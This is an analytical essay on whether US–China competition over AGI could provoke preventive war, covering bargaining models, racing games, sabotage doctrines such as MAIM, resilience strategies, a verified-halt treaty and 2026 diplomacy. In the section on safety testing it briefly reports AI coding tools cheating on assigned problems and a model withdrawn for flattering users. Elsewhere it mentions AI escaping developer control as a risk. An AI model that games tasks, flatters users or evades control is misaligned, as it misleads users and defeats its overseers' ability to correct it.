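Political scientists call part of this process a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another feel less safe. The problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, and with AI the two are hard to distinguish. A model that finds flaws in its owner's software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in a rival's, and foreign analysts can't count such models as they once counted missiles.

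Fear alone does not explain why states fight. War destroys things both sides want, so two governments that could foresee the outcome would do better to agree to it without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that a theory of war has to explain what prevents such a deal, and that the usual accounts of the security dilemma do not.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1. The first would win a war with probability 0.55, and fighting would reduce each state's payoff by 0.25. War is then worth 0.30 to the first state and 0.20 to the second. Any deal that gives the first state between 0.30 and 0.80 leaves both better off than fighting.

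Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still miss a settlement that both sides prefer to war. One is that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and may gain from lying about it. A country behind in AI might pretend to be close to AGI to get better terms, while one that was ahead might hide its lead to avoid an attack. Either could prove its true position by opening its laboratories, but that would give away its methods.

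The other reason is the commitment problem, which means a deal can fail because one side would have an incentive to break it later and no higher authority could stop it. Fearon traced preventive war to this problem rather than to the growth of a rival's power in itself. A rising state would offer concessions to avoid a war while it is still weak, but it cannot credibly promise to keep making them once it is strong. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons to superintelligence and considers the commitment problem more dangerous.

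The speed of the change matters too. Suppose two states share a benefit worth 1 a year for 21 years. One expects its rival to build AGI, after which its own share would fall to 0.1 a year. If it attacks now, it expects an average of 0.30 a year, or 6.3 in total. If AGI is a year away, the threatened state would get only 3 in total even if its rival gave it the entire benefit for that year, so it would do better to attack. If AGI is ten years away, the rival can prevent an attack by giving it slightly more than 0.52 a year until AGI arrives. The slower change leaves time to compensate the threatened state in advance, so it does not have to rely on a promise.

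Patell and Guest explain why an American promise of restraint would be especially hard to believe. AGI might make the United States so rich and powerful that penalties that seem large today would no longer matter. American intentions might also change, because elections bring in new leaders and power can alter what leaders want. A president could make the promise to Beijing publicly, but American voters might not punish a successor for breaking it, particularly if the United States gained. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they could do so only if they still had some power.

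However, China's leaders would need complete reassurance only if they were certain that AGI could bring dominance, and that the United States was about to get it and would use it to threaten China's survival. If they doubted any of these, a modest increase in trust might be enough. The promise might also need to last only until China caught up.

### A model of the decision to attack

The following model and its numbers are invented for illustration. A state compares what it expects from attacking now with what it expects from waiting, and attacks if

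p − c > (1 − q)v + qs

Here p is the share of power and wealth that the state expects to get by fighting, c is the cost of fighting, and q is the chance that the rival gets AGI. The state's share will be s if the rival gets AGI and v if it does not.

If p = 0.55, c = 0.25, v = 0.5 and s = 0.1, attacking is worth 0.30 and waiting is worth 0.5 − 0.4q, so the state attacks once q passes 50 percent. If its leaders instead think second place would be unpleasant but bearable, and put s at 0.4, waiting is worth at least 0.4 even if the rival is certain to succeed, so the state never attacks. If waiting is better than attacking when the rival fails, a high q can lead to war only if s is less than p − c, which means that the state's leaders consider coming second worse than fighting.

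Leaders have to estimate all these numbers. The formula depends only on what they believe about the rival's progress, so a false belief can cause a war as easily as a true one. In the earlier example of hidden programmes, officials who counted one defector's report twice put the probability of a programme at 65 percent when it should have been 24 percent. If such a programme were the rival's only route to AGI and certain to succeed, that mistake would lead leaders who put s at 0.1 to start a war.

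Estimates of s can be just as dangerous, and experts influence them. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. They could explain to leaders how powerful AI might become, but this could make a preventive attack more tempting. Or they could say little and hope that the technology proves stabilising when it arrives. Saying little would also leave leaders without the plans described earlier. A better course would be to explain both what AGI might do and why second place might be bearable.

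A state that already had AGI might also attack to keep its monopoly. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state was relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. The model provides one possible explanation. Suppose AGI has made victory more likely and reduced the losses from fighting, so that p = 0.85 and c = 0.10. The leader expects a share of 0.9 if it keeps its monopoly and 0.5 if the rival catches up. Attacking is worth p − c = 0.75, so the leader attacks once the chance that the rival will catch up passes 37.5 percent, even though being caught would still leave it with an equal share.

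### Why both countries might choose to race

The attack model assumes a race is already under way. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the earlier choice of whether to race. In its game, two identical countries each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. One country gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer the same damage, d, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

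Accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > d

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating while its rival does not. With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, it comes to 16. The results depend on whether the damage is smaller or larger than that:

| Choices | Payoffs if d = 10 | Payoffs if d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 each | 60 each |
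| One accelerates | 66 for the faster, 34 for the slower | 46 for the faster, 14 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the damage is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, yet both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. An agreement to slow down would fail because each would be tempted to cheat.

When the damage is 30, neither country gains by accelerating alone. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is a race, because a country whose rival is already accelerating will suffer the damage anyway and can at least improve its chance of being first by accelerating too. Game theorists call this a coordination game. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it is more than 53 percent sure that its rival will too. Two governments that both considered a race a terrible idea could therefore still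 end up in one because neither trusted the other. Abraham and colleagues conclude that shared concern about the risks is not enough to prevent a race without some way to verify what each country is doing.

They also studied a version in which the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. If r is the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, and each country sticks to one pace throughout, restraint is stable when

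((1 − r) ÷ r) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − d) < C − F

C is a country's payoff in each round while both keep to the normal pace, and F is its payoff from accelerating alone. With a damage of 10, the second bracket equals 6. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each round, C has to exceed F by only about 0.3. If the chance is 50 percent, C has to exceed F by 6. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when forecasts put AGI a year or two away than when it is distant and both countries have time to benefit from steady progress.

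Each country can also sustain restraint by threatening to race permanently if the other cheats. This works if AGI is far enough away, both countries are better off in the meantime if they both hold back than if they both race, and each can detect cheating. Chinese and American officials would struggle to detect cheating because they can see so little of each other's laboratories.

The study's main result depends heavily on its assumptions, as Abraham and colleagues partly acknowledge. They assume that both countries agree about the size of the prize and the damage, and that accelerating improves the chance of winning. If accidents caused a public backlash that stopped the faster country, or if the second country could copy the winner cheaply, the countries would have less reason to race. The game also doesn't let either country attack.

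*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the rivalry between the United States and China. In its simplest model, the two countries sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Adding any of wonder weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. But Root also finds that an accumulation of shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

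### Whether the wait or the speed is more dangerous

The collection by Kreps and colleagues includes conflicting views on when the danger is greatest. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks it is the period before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do or what would provoke them. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A longer period gives states more chances to miscalculate, so a fast race might be safer than a slow one, provided that each side could follow the other's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power. Kreps adds that AGI itself could help prevent wars by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

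Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the speed of AI progress could lead to war. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Cold War deterrence became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thought, whereas AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months. A government might attack on incomplete information because it thought it had no time to get more. Brundage also fears a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated weapons react to each other and do great harm before people understand what is happening. Mueller is more sceptical about accidental wars and considers the historical evidence against them strong, though that evidence comes from wars in which people had time to change their minds.

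Kreps's argument depends on the racers being open with each other. She acknowledges that a state showing its progress could lose out to one that hides it. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report suggest that such openness will be hard to achieve. A fast, secret race would combine the danger Kreps describes with the one Brundage describes.

Transparency would not always prevent war either. In the attack model, a state that puts q at 40 percent waits, even if it thinks coming second would be terrible. If it then receives clear proof that its rival is a month from AGI, q rises to nearly 100 percent and it attacks. Uncertainty therefore prevents some wars, although it causes others. Transparency is most useful when the truth is reassuring, for example when a feared programme does not exist.

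### Does racing weaken safety testing?

A separate claim is that competition makes AI developers cut corners, which could be true even if no government considered a preventive attack. This could lead to war if a badly tested model broke into another country's networks and that country blamed the government of the developer's home country.

Brundage's evidence all dates from 2025 or earlier. AI companies' published reports described outside safety tests lasting a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed releasing models for many months. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and coding tools from Anthropic and others sometimes cheated on the problems people gave them. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did.

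The policies are good evidence that companies expected competition to put pressure on safety. The shorter tests are more ambiguous, because experienced testers may need less time. Brundage replies that if experience fully explained the shorter tests, companies would have fixed more of the known or easily discoverable problems before release. But the number of users was also growing, and more users find more faults. Better evidence would come from comparing how long the same company tests similar models with and without a close competitor.

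Governments can cut corners on safety too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes politicians and companies citing the race with China to argue against safety rules. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The ban did not pass. Hegseth's "speed wins" memo is a more direct example, since it governs how the Pentagon adopts AI.

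Abiri disputes the assumption that dropping safety rules gives a country a lasting lead. By one measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. But CAISI later found much larger gaps on private benchmarks than on public ones, so this figure probably exaggerates how far China had caught up. Abiri also argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. That may be true of some rules, but a government that believes in a first-mover advantage will still care if a test delays a release by two months.

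### Would AGI bring sudden dominance?

The case for a preventive war fails if a state could tolerate coming second in the race to AGI, and there are good reasons to think it could. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that nuclear powers would probably remain vulnerable to each other even with AGI. To end that vulnerability, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

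A disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If a country had 12 missile submarines at sea and an attacker had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 12 would be only 54 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying all 12, the attacker would need a 99.92 percent chance against each. The defender could also add decoys, isolate its command networks from the internet or choose its routes at random, which even a superintelligence could not predict. A missile shield would face similar difficulties, and an enemy could get around it with nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs.

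North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its small nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Similarly, the United States could not safely invade China even if AGI made it ten times richer. Fearon's argument implies a higher value of s in the attack model, where s is the share that a nuclear power can expect if its rival gets AGI.

Some technical experts are less confident that nuclear forces will stay safe. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), considers what would happen if AI made research on underwater sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, navies would face a century's worth of progress in detecting submarines, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. Fearon notes that if submarines became easy to find in the oceans,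 countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. But such measures take time, and he accepts that the arms racing needed to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. Mueller replies that even if a disarming strike is a fantasy, leaders who fear that a rival is about to achieve one may still attack.

Horowitz's finding about the value of adopting a technology well undermines the idea that the first mover gains a lasting advantage. AllMind AI's *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* summarises an essay in which he and Lauren Kahn urge the United States to spread existing AI through government and industry instead of chasing a speculative superintelligence. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a military that cannot absorb AI is like a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". An article from West Point's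 Modern War Institute says that rivals can now copy AI breakthroughs within months or even weeks, so the advantage goes to whoever has the computing power, talent and organisation to use them. If China is eight months behind and the Pentagon needs three years to adopt a new model, the United States would lose its lead before its armed forces could use it.

Believers in sudden dominance reply that AGI could speed up its own adoption by writing software, redesigning factories and training staff. Some weapons also need little adoption. The owner of a model that finds flaws in an enemy's networks can use it as soon as they have the chips to run it. This reply is strongest for cyberattacks and weakest for anything that requires new ships, aircraft or missiles. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs production lines, and that an army must make thousands of decisions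 about how to use each new weapon.

Institutions may also limit how fast everything else changes. Fearon argues that big changes require many people and organisations, who often want different things, to alter their daily work. AGI could suggest better plans, but it could not remove these disagreements. Running a war is also a very open-ended task, whereas AI's rapid advances, according to Pruet and colleagues, have favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers, such as those in mathematics and science.

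If institutions do set the pace, power would shift gradually, giving governments time to bargain. In the example of the two states sharing a yearly benefit, a peaceful bargain was possible when the shift took ten years but not when it took one. But leaders have to judge the pace in advance. A government that saw its rival's AI research speeding up could not be sure that the rival's army would be slow to use the results, and might not want to risk its survival on that assumption.

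Some sceptics doubt the concept of AGI itself. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, notes that definitions range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superhuman life, and is suspicious of the excitement. Fighting a war over who builds AGI first makes little sense if nobody can say what it is, but people can still fear it, and the vagueness lets each government imagine the worst version.

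### Would anyone attack?

Several of the specialists described earlier believe that China is not racing to AGI. If they are right, China is unlikely to get there first, and the United States has little reason to attack it. This weakens China's reasons for attacking the United States less, because those depend on how close the Americans are to AGI. But Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to come second. They could let American companies do the expensive work, steal or copy the results, and then put them to better use. An attack would interrupt the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

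The historical record is more reassuring. Israel attacked nuclear programmes in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's in June 2025, but none of the countries attacked had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with. Attacking a country that has one is riskier. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, but Moscow never carried one out, even though China had only a small arsenal at the time.

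This record is evidence against the premise that frightened leaders would rather fight than come second. If the risk of nuclear retaliation raises c from 0.25 to 0.50 in the attack model, attacking is worth 0.05. That is less than the 0.1 the state expects if its rival gets AGI, so the state never attacks. This is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's judgment that war is unlikely.

Those who take the danger seriously reply that no nuclear power has ever believed a rival was about to make its deterrent useless. If Chinese leaders believed this about a rival, they would see little safety in waiting. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought the alternative was worse. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had no nuclear weapons then and Japan's leaders could hope for a limited war.

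Sabotage is more likely than a missile strike, because it costs less and the attacker may be able to deny it. In the attack model, a state might expect a share of 0.5 if its rival fails and 0.1 if its rival succeeds. Sabotage that lowers the rival's chance of success by 20 percentage points would then raise the state's expected share by 0.08, which may be worth a small risk of discovery. If the state expected 0.4 when its rival succeeds, the same sabotage would raise its expected share by only 0.02.

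Mueller observes that attacks small enough to hide may also do little damage. They could still start a larger conflict if the victim overestimated them or blamed the wrong country. A fire at an American data centre might come from Chinese sabotage or a faulty battery, and the president might have to respond before investigators knew which.

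## Choosing a strategy when a rival is close to AGI

A president who believed that China was months away from AGI could try to build it first, threaten to wreck the Chinese project, prepare the country to live with a Chinese AGI, offer Beijing mutual restraint, or seek a verified halt. American analysts have argued for each option. They disagree mainly about how sudden the effects of AGI would be and how much one government can learn about another's laboratories.

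| Strategy | What it assumes | What Washington must know | How it fails | Effect on the risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to be first | Whoever gets AGI first keeps a lasting advantage | Whether China is racing too, and how far American developers have got | China steals the result, or haste produces a system nobody controls | Raises it, most of all in the last months before AGI |
| Threaten sabotage | A state would rather wreck a rival's project than live with its success | When a project has crossed the line | Nobody can tell where the line is, or the damaged project recovers | Lowers it if the threat deters, raises it if an alarm is false |
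| Ride it out | A prepared country can survive a rival's AGI | Its own weak points | AGI defeats a defence faster than engineers can replace it | Lowers it, unless the preparations look offensive |
| Restrain and reassure | AGI arrives gradually and unevenly | Whether China is keeping its word | A sudden leap, or a broken promise | Lowers it if both sides believe the promises |
| Halt under inspection | Superintelligence would endanger everyone, and both governments accept this | Where nearly all AI chips are and what they are doing | A secret project, or a method that needs few chips | Removes the race, but enforcement could start a fight |

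A government could combine some of these strategies. For instance, it could strengthen its networks while racing, but it could hardly promise to leave Chinese data centres alone while threatening to sabotage them.

### Racing to be first

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI projects its highest priority rating for scarce supplies. The commission defined AGI as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, a much stricter standard than Mitre's. It offered little evidence that Beijing was also racing to acquire AGI.

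The best argument for racing is that a lead gives the leader time. A country with a one-year lead, unlike one with a one-month lead, can take six months to test its model and still finish first. The United States also has far more computing power than China, so it has a good chance of winning. But a lead improves safety only if the country uses some of it for testing, and leaders who fear coming second will be reluctant to give up any of it.

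Critics argue that racing to build AGI first is self-defeating. A crash programme is unnecessary unless AGI would bring dominance, and in that case China has a strong reason to attack before the programme succeeds, while the United States would be building its most dangerous technology in a hurry. An American victory could also leave enormous power with whoever controlled the system, including power over other Americans.

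Supporters can reply that AGI may bring a large advantage but not dominance, which would make it worth getting early but not worth fighting a war to keep from a rival. That position is reasonable, but it is a better argument for ordinary competition than for a Manhattan Project. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* objects that Washington is copying the races for the atomic bomb and for space, and so misunderstands the contest with China.

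The original Manhattan Project also lost secrets to Soviet spies, who passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 was close to a copy. An AGI's weights would be easier to use than a bomb design, so the United States could pay for a crash programme that ends up giving its rival AGI too.

Racing is attractive in practice because officials can do it without knowing much about China, but acting on so little knowledge is also dangerous. The Manhattan Project began because of a German bomb programme that never got close to success, and a country that races because it assumes its rival is racing can prompt the rival to start.

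### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former CEO of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence undisturbed. They reason that the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of its superintelligence, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. A threatened state would therefore prefer to disable the project early. Because every great power can foresee this, they conclude, none would dare to openly bid for superintelligence.

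"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this threat of sabotage "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The sabotage might be covert or open, and might range from disruption to physical attack. The wider strategy also includes keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and keeping the American economy competitive. To make the stand-off less dangerous, the paper suggests that governments explain to each other how they would escalate, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

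Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), objected to the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They doubt that either country could disable the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence would be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious moment to act. And a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to block the attack, which gives each side a reason to hurry.

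Even a successful attack might not delay a rival for long. Suppose a Chinese developer needs four more months of computing to finish a model, and an attack destroys a third of its chips. If the work slows in proportion, it will take six months, a delay of only two. China would also have a grievance against the United States and a reason to hide its remaining chips. Destroying three-quarters of the chips would extend the work to 16 months, but that attack would be much harder to present as anything short of war.

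American data centres would be targets under the same doctrine. The United States keeps more of its computing in a few enormous sites (Colossus 2 has roughly 14 times the capacity of Horinger), so it has more to lose if attacks on data centres become normal. Private companies would also face this threat. If an American developer began to automate its research without telling Washington, Beijing might interpret this as a national bid for dominance, even though the president had not ordered one.

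METR's doubts about Anthropic's own warning threshold suggest that the line would be hard to recognise even with good access. Chinese intelligence officers studying Anthropic from outside, or American officers studying DeepSeek, would know far less.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence became stable because each side had weapons that would survive an attack, so neither could win by striking first or had to act on a doubtful warning. MAIM depends on each side being able and willing to strike first. The RAND critics expected the result to be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

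Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, answered the critics later in 2025. They argued mainly that states afraid of a rival's superintelligence would be tempted to sabotage it whether or not anyone adopted a doctrine. Clear red lines and better communication could make the situation more stable, while ignoring the temptation would leave each government guessing what the other would tolerate. They also thought the alternatives were worse. A defender can add that nuclear deterrence has always involved some ambiguity about what would provoke a response.

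The prediction that states will attack or sabotage a rival's AGI project is hard to dismiss, because states have sabotaged nuclear programmes, and the United States and Israel have bombed them. The case for threatening to do so is weaker. A government can acknowledge the temptation without promising to act on it, and can try to reduce it by making its own projects less frightening and its own defences less fragile. Ambiguity about when a nuclear state would respond is also tolerable because the usual red line is an attack, which is hard to miss. With AGI, a state could easily overlook an unusually successful training run by a rival, or believe one had happened when it hadn't.

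### Riding it out

Frelinger and Mueller took the idea for their "AGI Rideout" strategy from the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND analyst, found that a surprise attack could destroy many American bombers on their overseas bases. Such a force is dangerous to its owner, who in a crisis must use it or risk losing it. The United States responded by building forces that could ride out an attack, and later put missiles in hardened silos and submarines. When a false warning appeared on American screens in 1979, officers had time to check it partly because the country could still have retaliated after a real attack.

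In the AGI version, the United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that a rival's AI might produce. Frelinger and Mueller intend this strategy to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes and to leave later presidents as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Redundant computing sites could reduce the incentive to attack an AGI project. If a developer kept all its computing at one site, a single attack could end its project. If it spread the work over ten equal sites with 20 percent more capacity than it needed, losing two of them would leave it with 96 percent of what it needed. Knowing this, an attacker would expect to gain much less from an attack, and an American president would have less reason to strike first out of fear.

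This strategy depends less on judgments about China than any other in the table, because officials need to find their own country's weak points, which they can inspect. The measures would also help against a rogue AI or a criminal gang, as long as the damage came through systems that engineers can defend.

The strategy fails if AGI defeats something that cannot be repaired in time. Engineers can fix a software flaw within days, but a navy whose submarines had become detectable might need decades to find another way to hide its missiles. Some preparations could also frighten China. A system for shooting down AI-guided drones looks defensive, but a better missile shield could lead Beijing to think that Washington was preparing to strike and wanted protection from retaliation.

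Another weakness is that riding out the transition does nothing to slow it. If the main danger is an AI that escapes its developers' control, sturdy power stations make a country somewhat safer but don't make the escape less likely. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy works best against the danger that interests them most, a war that starts because one side expects to lose the race.

### Restraint and reassurance

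Mazarr shares much of this thinking but asks for more diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would adopt the promise as official doctrine. It would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that other countries did not conclude it meant to subjugate them. The two governments could begin by cooperating against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

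Mazarr calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". Besides the promises, it includes intensive intelligence on AI progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and broad resilience, which he considers the most important part. The promises depend on these other measures because leaders facing a terrible loss would be tempted to break a promise not to attack, and everyone would know it (the commitment problem described earlier). A country that could survive a rival's AGI would have less reason to attack, which would make its promise more credible.

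The argument rests on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will emerge from many small steps, over a longer period than some enthusiasts suggest, and at different times in different fields. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, are so complicated that more intelligence would not translate directly into better results. Discoveries would still have to be tested and factories built. If the forecast is right, neither country could gain permanent dominance in a single month, and the greater danger would be a growing number of separate attacks and accidents.

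The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic somewhat weakens the case for expecting a long transition, but most of the rest of the forecast still holds. A company can double the pace of its research without making any army twice as strong. Mazarr also concedes that perceptions matter as much as reality. If Chinese leaders expected a sudden American breakthrough, even a gradual one could provoke them.

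His own measures partly conflict. He suggests concealing and dispersing parts of American AI to protect it from attack, but he also wants transparency and reliable intelligence about each side's progress. A Chinese analyst who saw American companies moving chips to concealed sites would find it harder to tell whether they were protecting an ordinary business or running a secret project. Armoured buildings and spare capacity would cause less suspicion than concealment.

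The RAND proposals also come from overlapping groups of researchers, so their agreement doesn't amount to separate endorsements of the same conclusion. Mueller helped write both AGI Rideout and the critique of MAIM, and Mazarr worked on that critique before proposing his alternative. Their arguments still deserve attention on their merits.

### A verified halt

The most restrictive proposal is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and research that brought superintelligence closer, though people could still use today's AI models. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used.

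Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent utilisation would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small undeclared cluster could not complete a banned training run quickly. Horinger could do it in under nine hours, which means inspectors would have to monitor large sites continuously instead of visiting once a year. The ban is also strict by present standards. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, took more than three times the permitted amount of computation.

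Supporters think both governments would prefer a mutual halt to a race if they understood the danger, and that each would race only because it expected the other to. They see verification as the remedy, and argue that a halt to building superintelligence would be unusually easy to verify because such a project would be large, distinct from ordinary commercial AI and separate from the rest of the economy.

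Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote about arms control for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more doubtful. Their earlier research on technologies with both civilian and military uses found that arms control is hardest when outsiders can't tell the two uses apart and the technology has spread through the economy. Inspectors then have to look at so much that they learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. The supporters' description fits a very large training run in a dedicated building, but not thousands of AI agents doing research in a commercial data centre, which may be how the last steps towards AGI happen.

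According to the draft, it could have prevented superintelligence if governments had put it into force when it was published. The draft acknowledges that the political will does not exist and that better methods could weaken it, since a model that needs a tenth of the computing power might fit under the limit. In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an American-Chinese agreement on AI arms control.

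Negotiating a treaty also takes time. SALT I, the first treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons, took two and a half years. A government that starts negotiating when its rival is months from AGI will probably be too late for a full treaty, although it might get a temporary freeze. The threat of force would remain even with a treaty, because the draft allows members to act against a state that pursues superintelligence anyway. If China joined but Russia did not, members might have to decide whether to attack a Russian data centre.

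### How the choice changes as AGI approaches

The best strategy may depend on how far each country has progressed toward AGI. In the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes divides the competition into four phases. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI. In the second, one state is on the cusp of it. In the third, that state has AGI and the other does not, and in the fourth, both have it.

While both countries are pursuing AGI but neither is close to it, nearly every option is available. Negotiators have time to build verification, engineers have time to strengthen networks, and a false alarm does less harm because nobody expects the contest to end soon. The temptation to attack is strongest when one country is close to AGI, and by then only preparations that officials have already made will help much.

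Once one state has AGI, it is too late for a rival to sabotage its training runs, but the rival could still try to limit how many copies run. The state without AGI would want to copy the technology and survive until it did. If both states had AGI, they would face some of the same problems as two nuclear powers, such as avoiding accidents and keeping the technology from terrorists. They would also share an interest in keeping control of their own systems.

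Stokes does not expect AGI to bring dominance automatically, because its owner would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and the system would have to do valuable work more cheaply than the alternatives. AGI might strengthen a country through economic growth, control of information or new military capabilities. It might also upset the country's politics, or harm its owner if people lost control of it. A state could therefore reach the third phase and gain less than its rival feared.

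The phases might also be hard to tell apart if AGI did not arrive at a definite moment or outsiders could not observe its arrival. American officials might think China was close to AGI when it already had it or was still years away. This is another reason to tie plans to abilities that testers can check.

For the dangerous middle phases, Stokes recommends an exercise in which players would decide when and how Washington should try to block a Chinese AGI. He has also urged the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to determine what intelligence they would need to justify such an attempt. The exercise could be useful even if it persuaded everyone that intervention was a bad idea. Players would have to say how sure they were, how long the Chinese project would take to recover and what they would do when Beijing retaliated. The exercise would be most informative if the intelligence were wrong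 in some runs.

News of such an exercise could alarm Beijing, however, especially if a leak revealed that the players had chosen to attack. The organisers could reduce the damage by including options to negotiate or do nothing, and by keeping the exercise separate from the units that would carry out an attack.

He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. This would help stabilise the contest in one respect. If each country expected to copy the other's AGI within months, coming second would be less damaging, and in the attack model a state that can tolerate coming second has no reason to start a preventive war. The United States would also be well placed to use a stolen model because it has many more chips than China.

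Preparing to steal a Chinese model means getting into the networks that hold it, and Chinese engineers who found the intruders might mistake them for saboteurs. The copy might also be dangerous. American engineers would not have seen its training, and its makers might not fully control it, so the Americans would need an isolated facility to study it before they used it. The United States could build that facility and train people to analyze unfamiliar models without breaking into any networks.

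### Where diplomacy stands

Talks between the two governments have advanced during 2026 but remain far from any of the agreements described above. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. American and Chinese teams discussed AI again in September during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

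Xi and Trump went into their September meeting at the White House with different positions. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. According to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same.

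They nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, and the Chinese one calls the same arrangement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Since the two governments use different names for the subject, officials should define their terms before anyone sends an urgent message about it.

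In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel would let either country alert the other quickly. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

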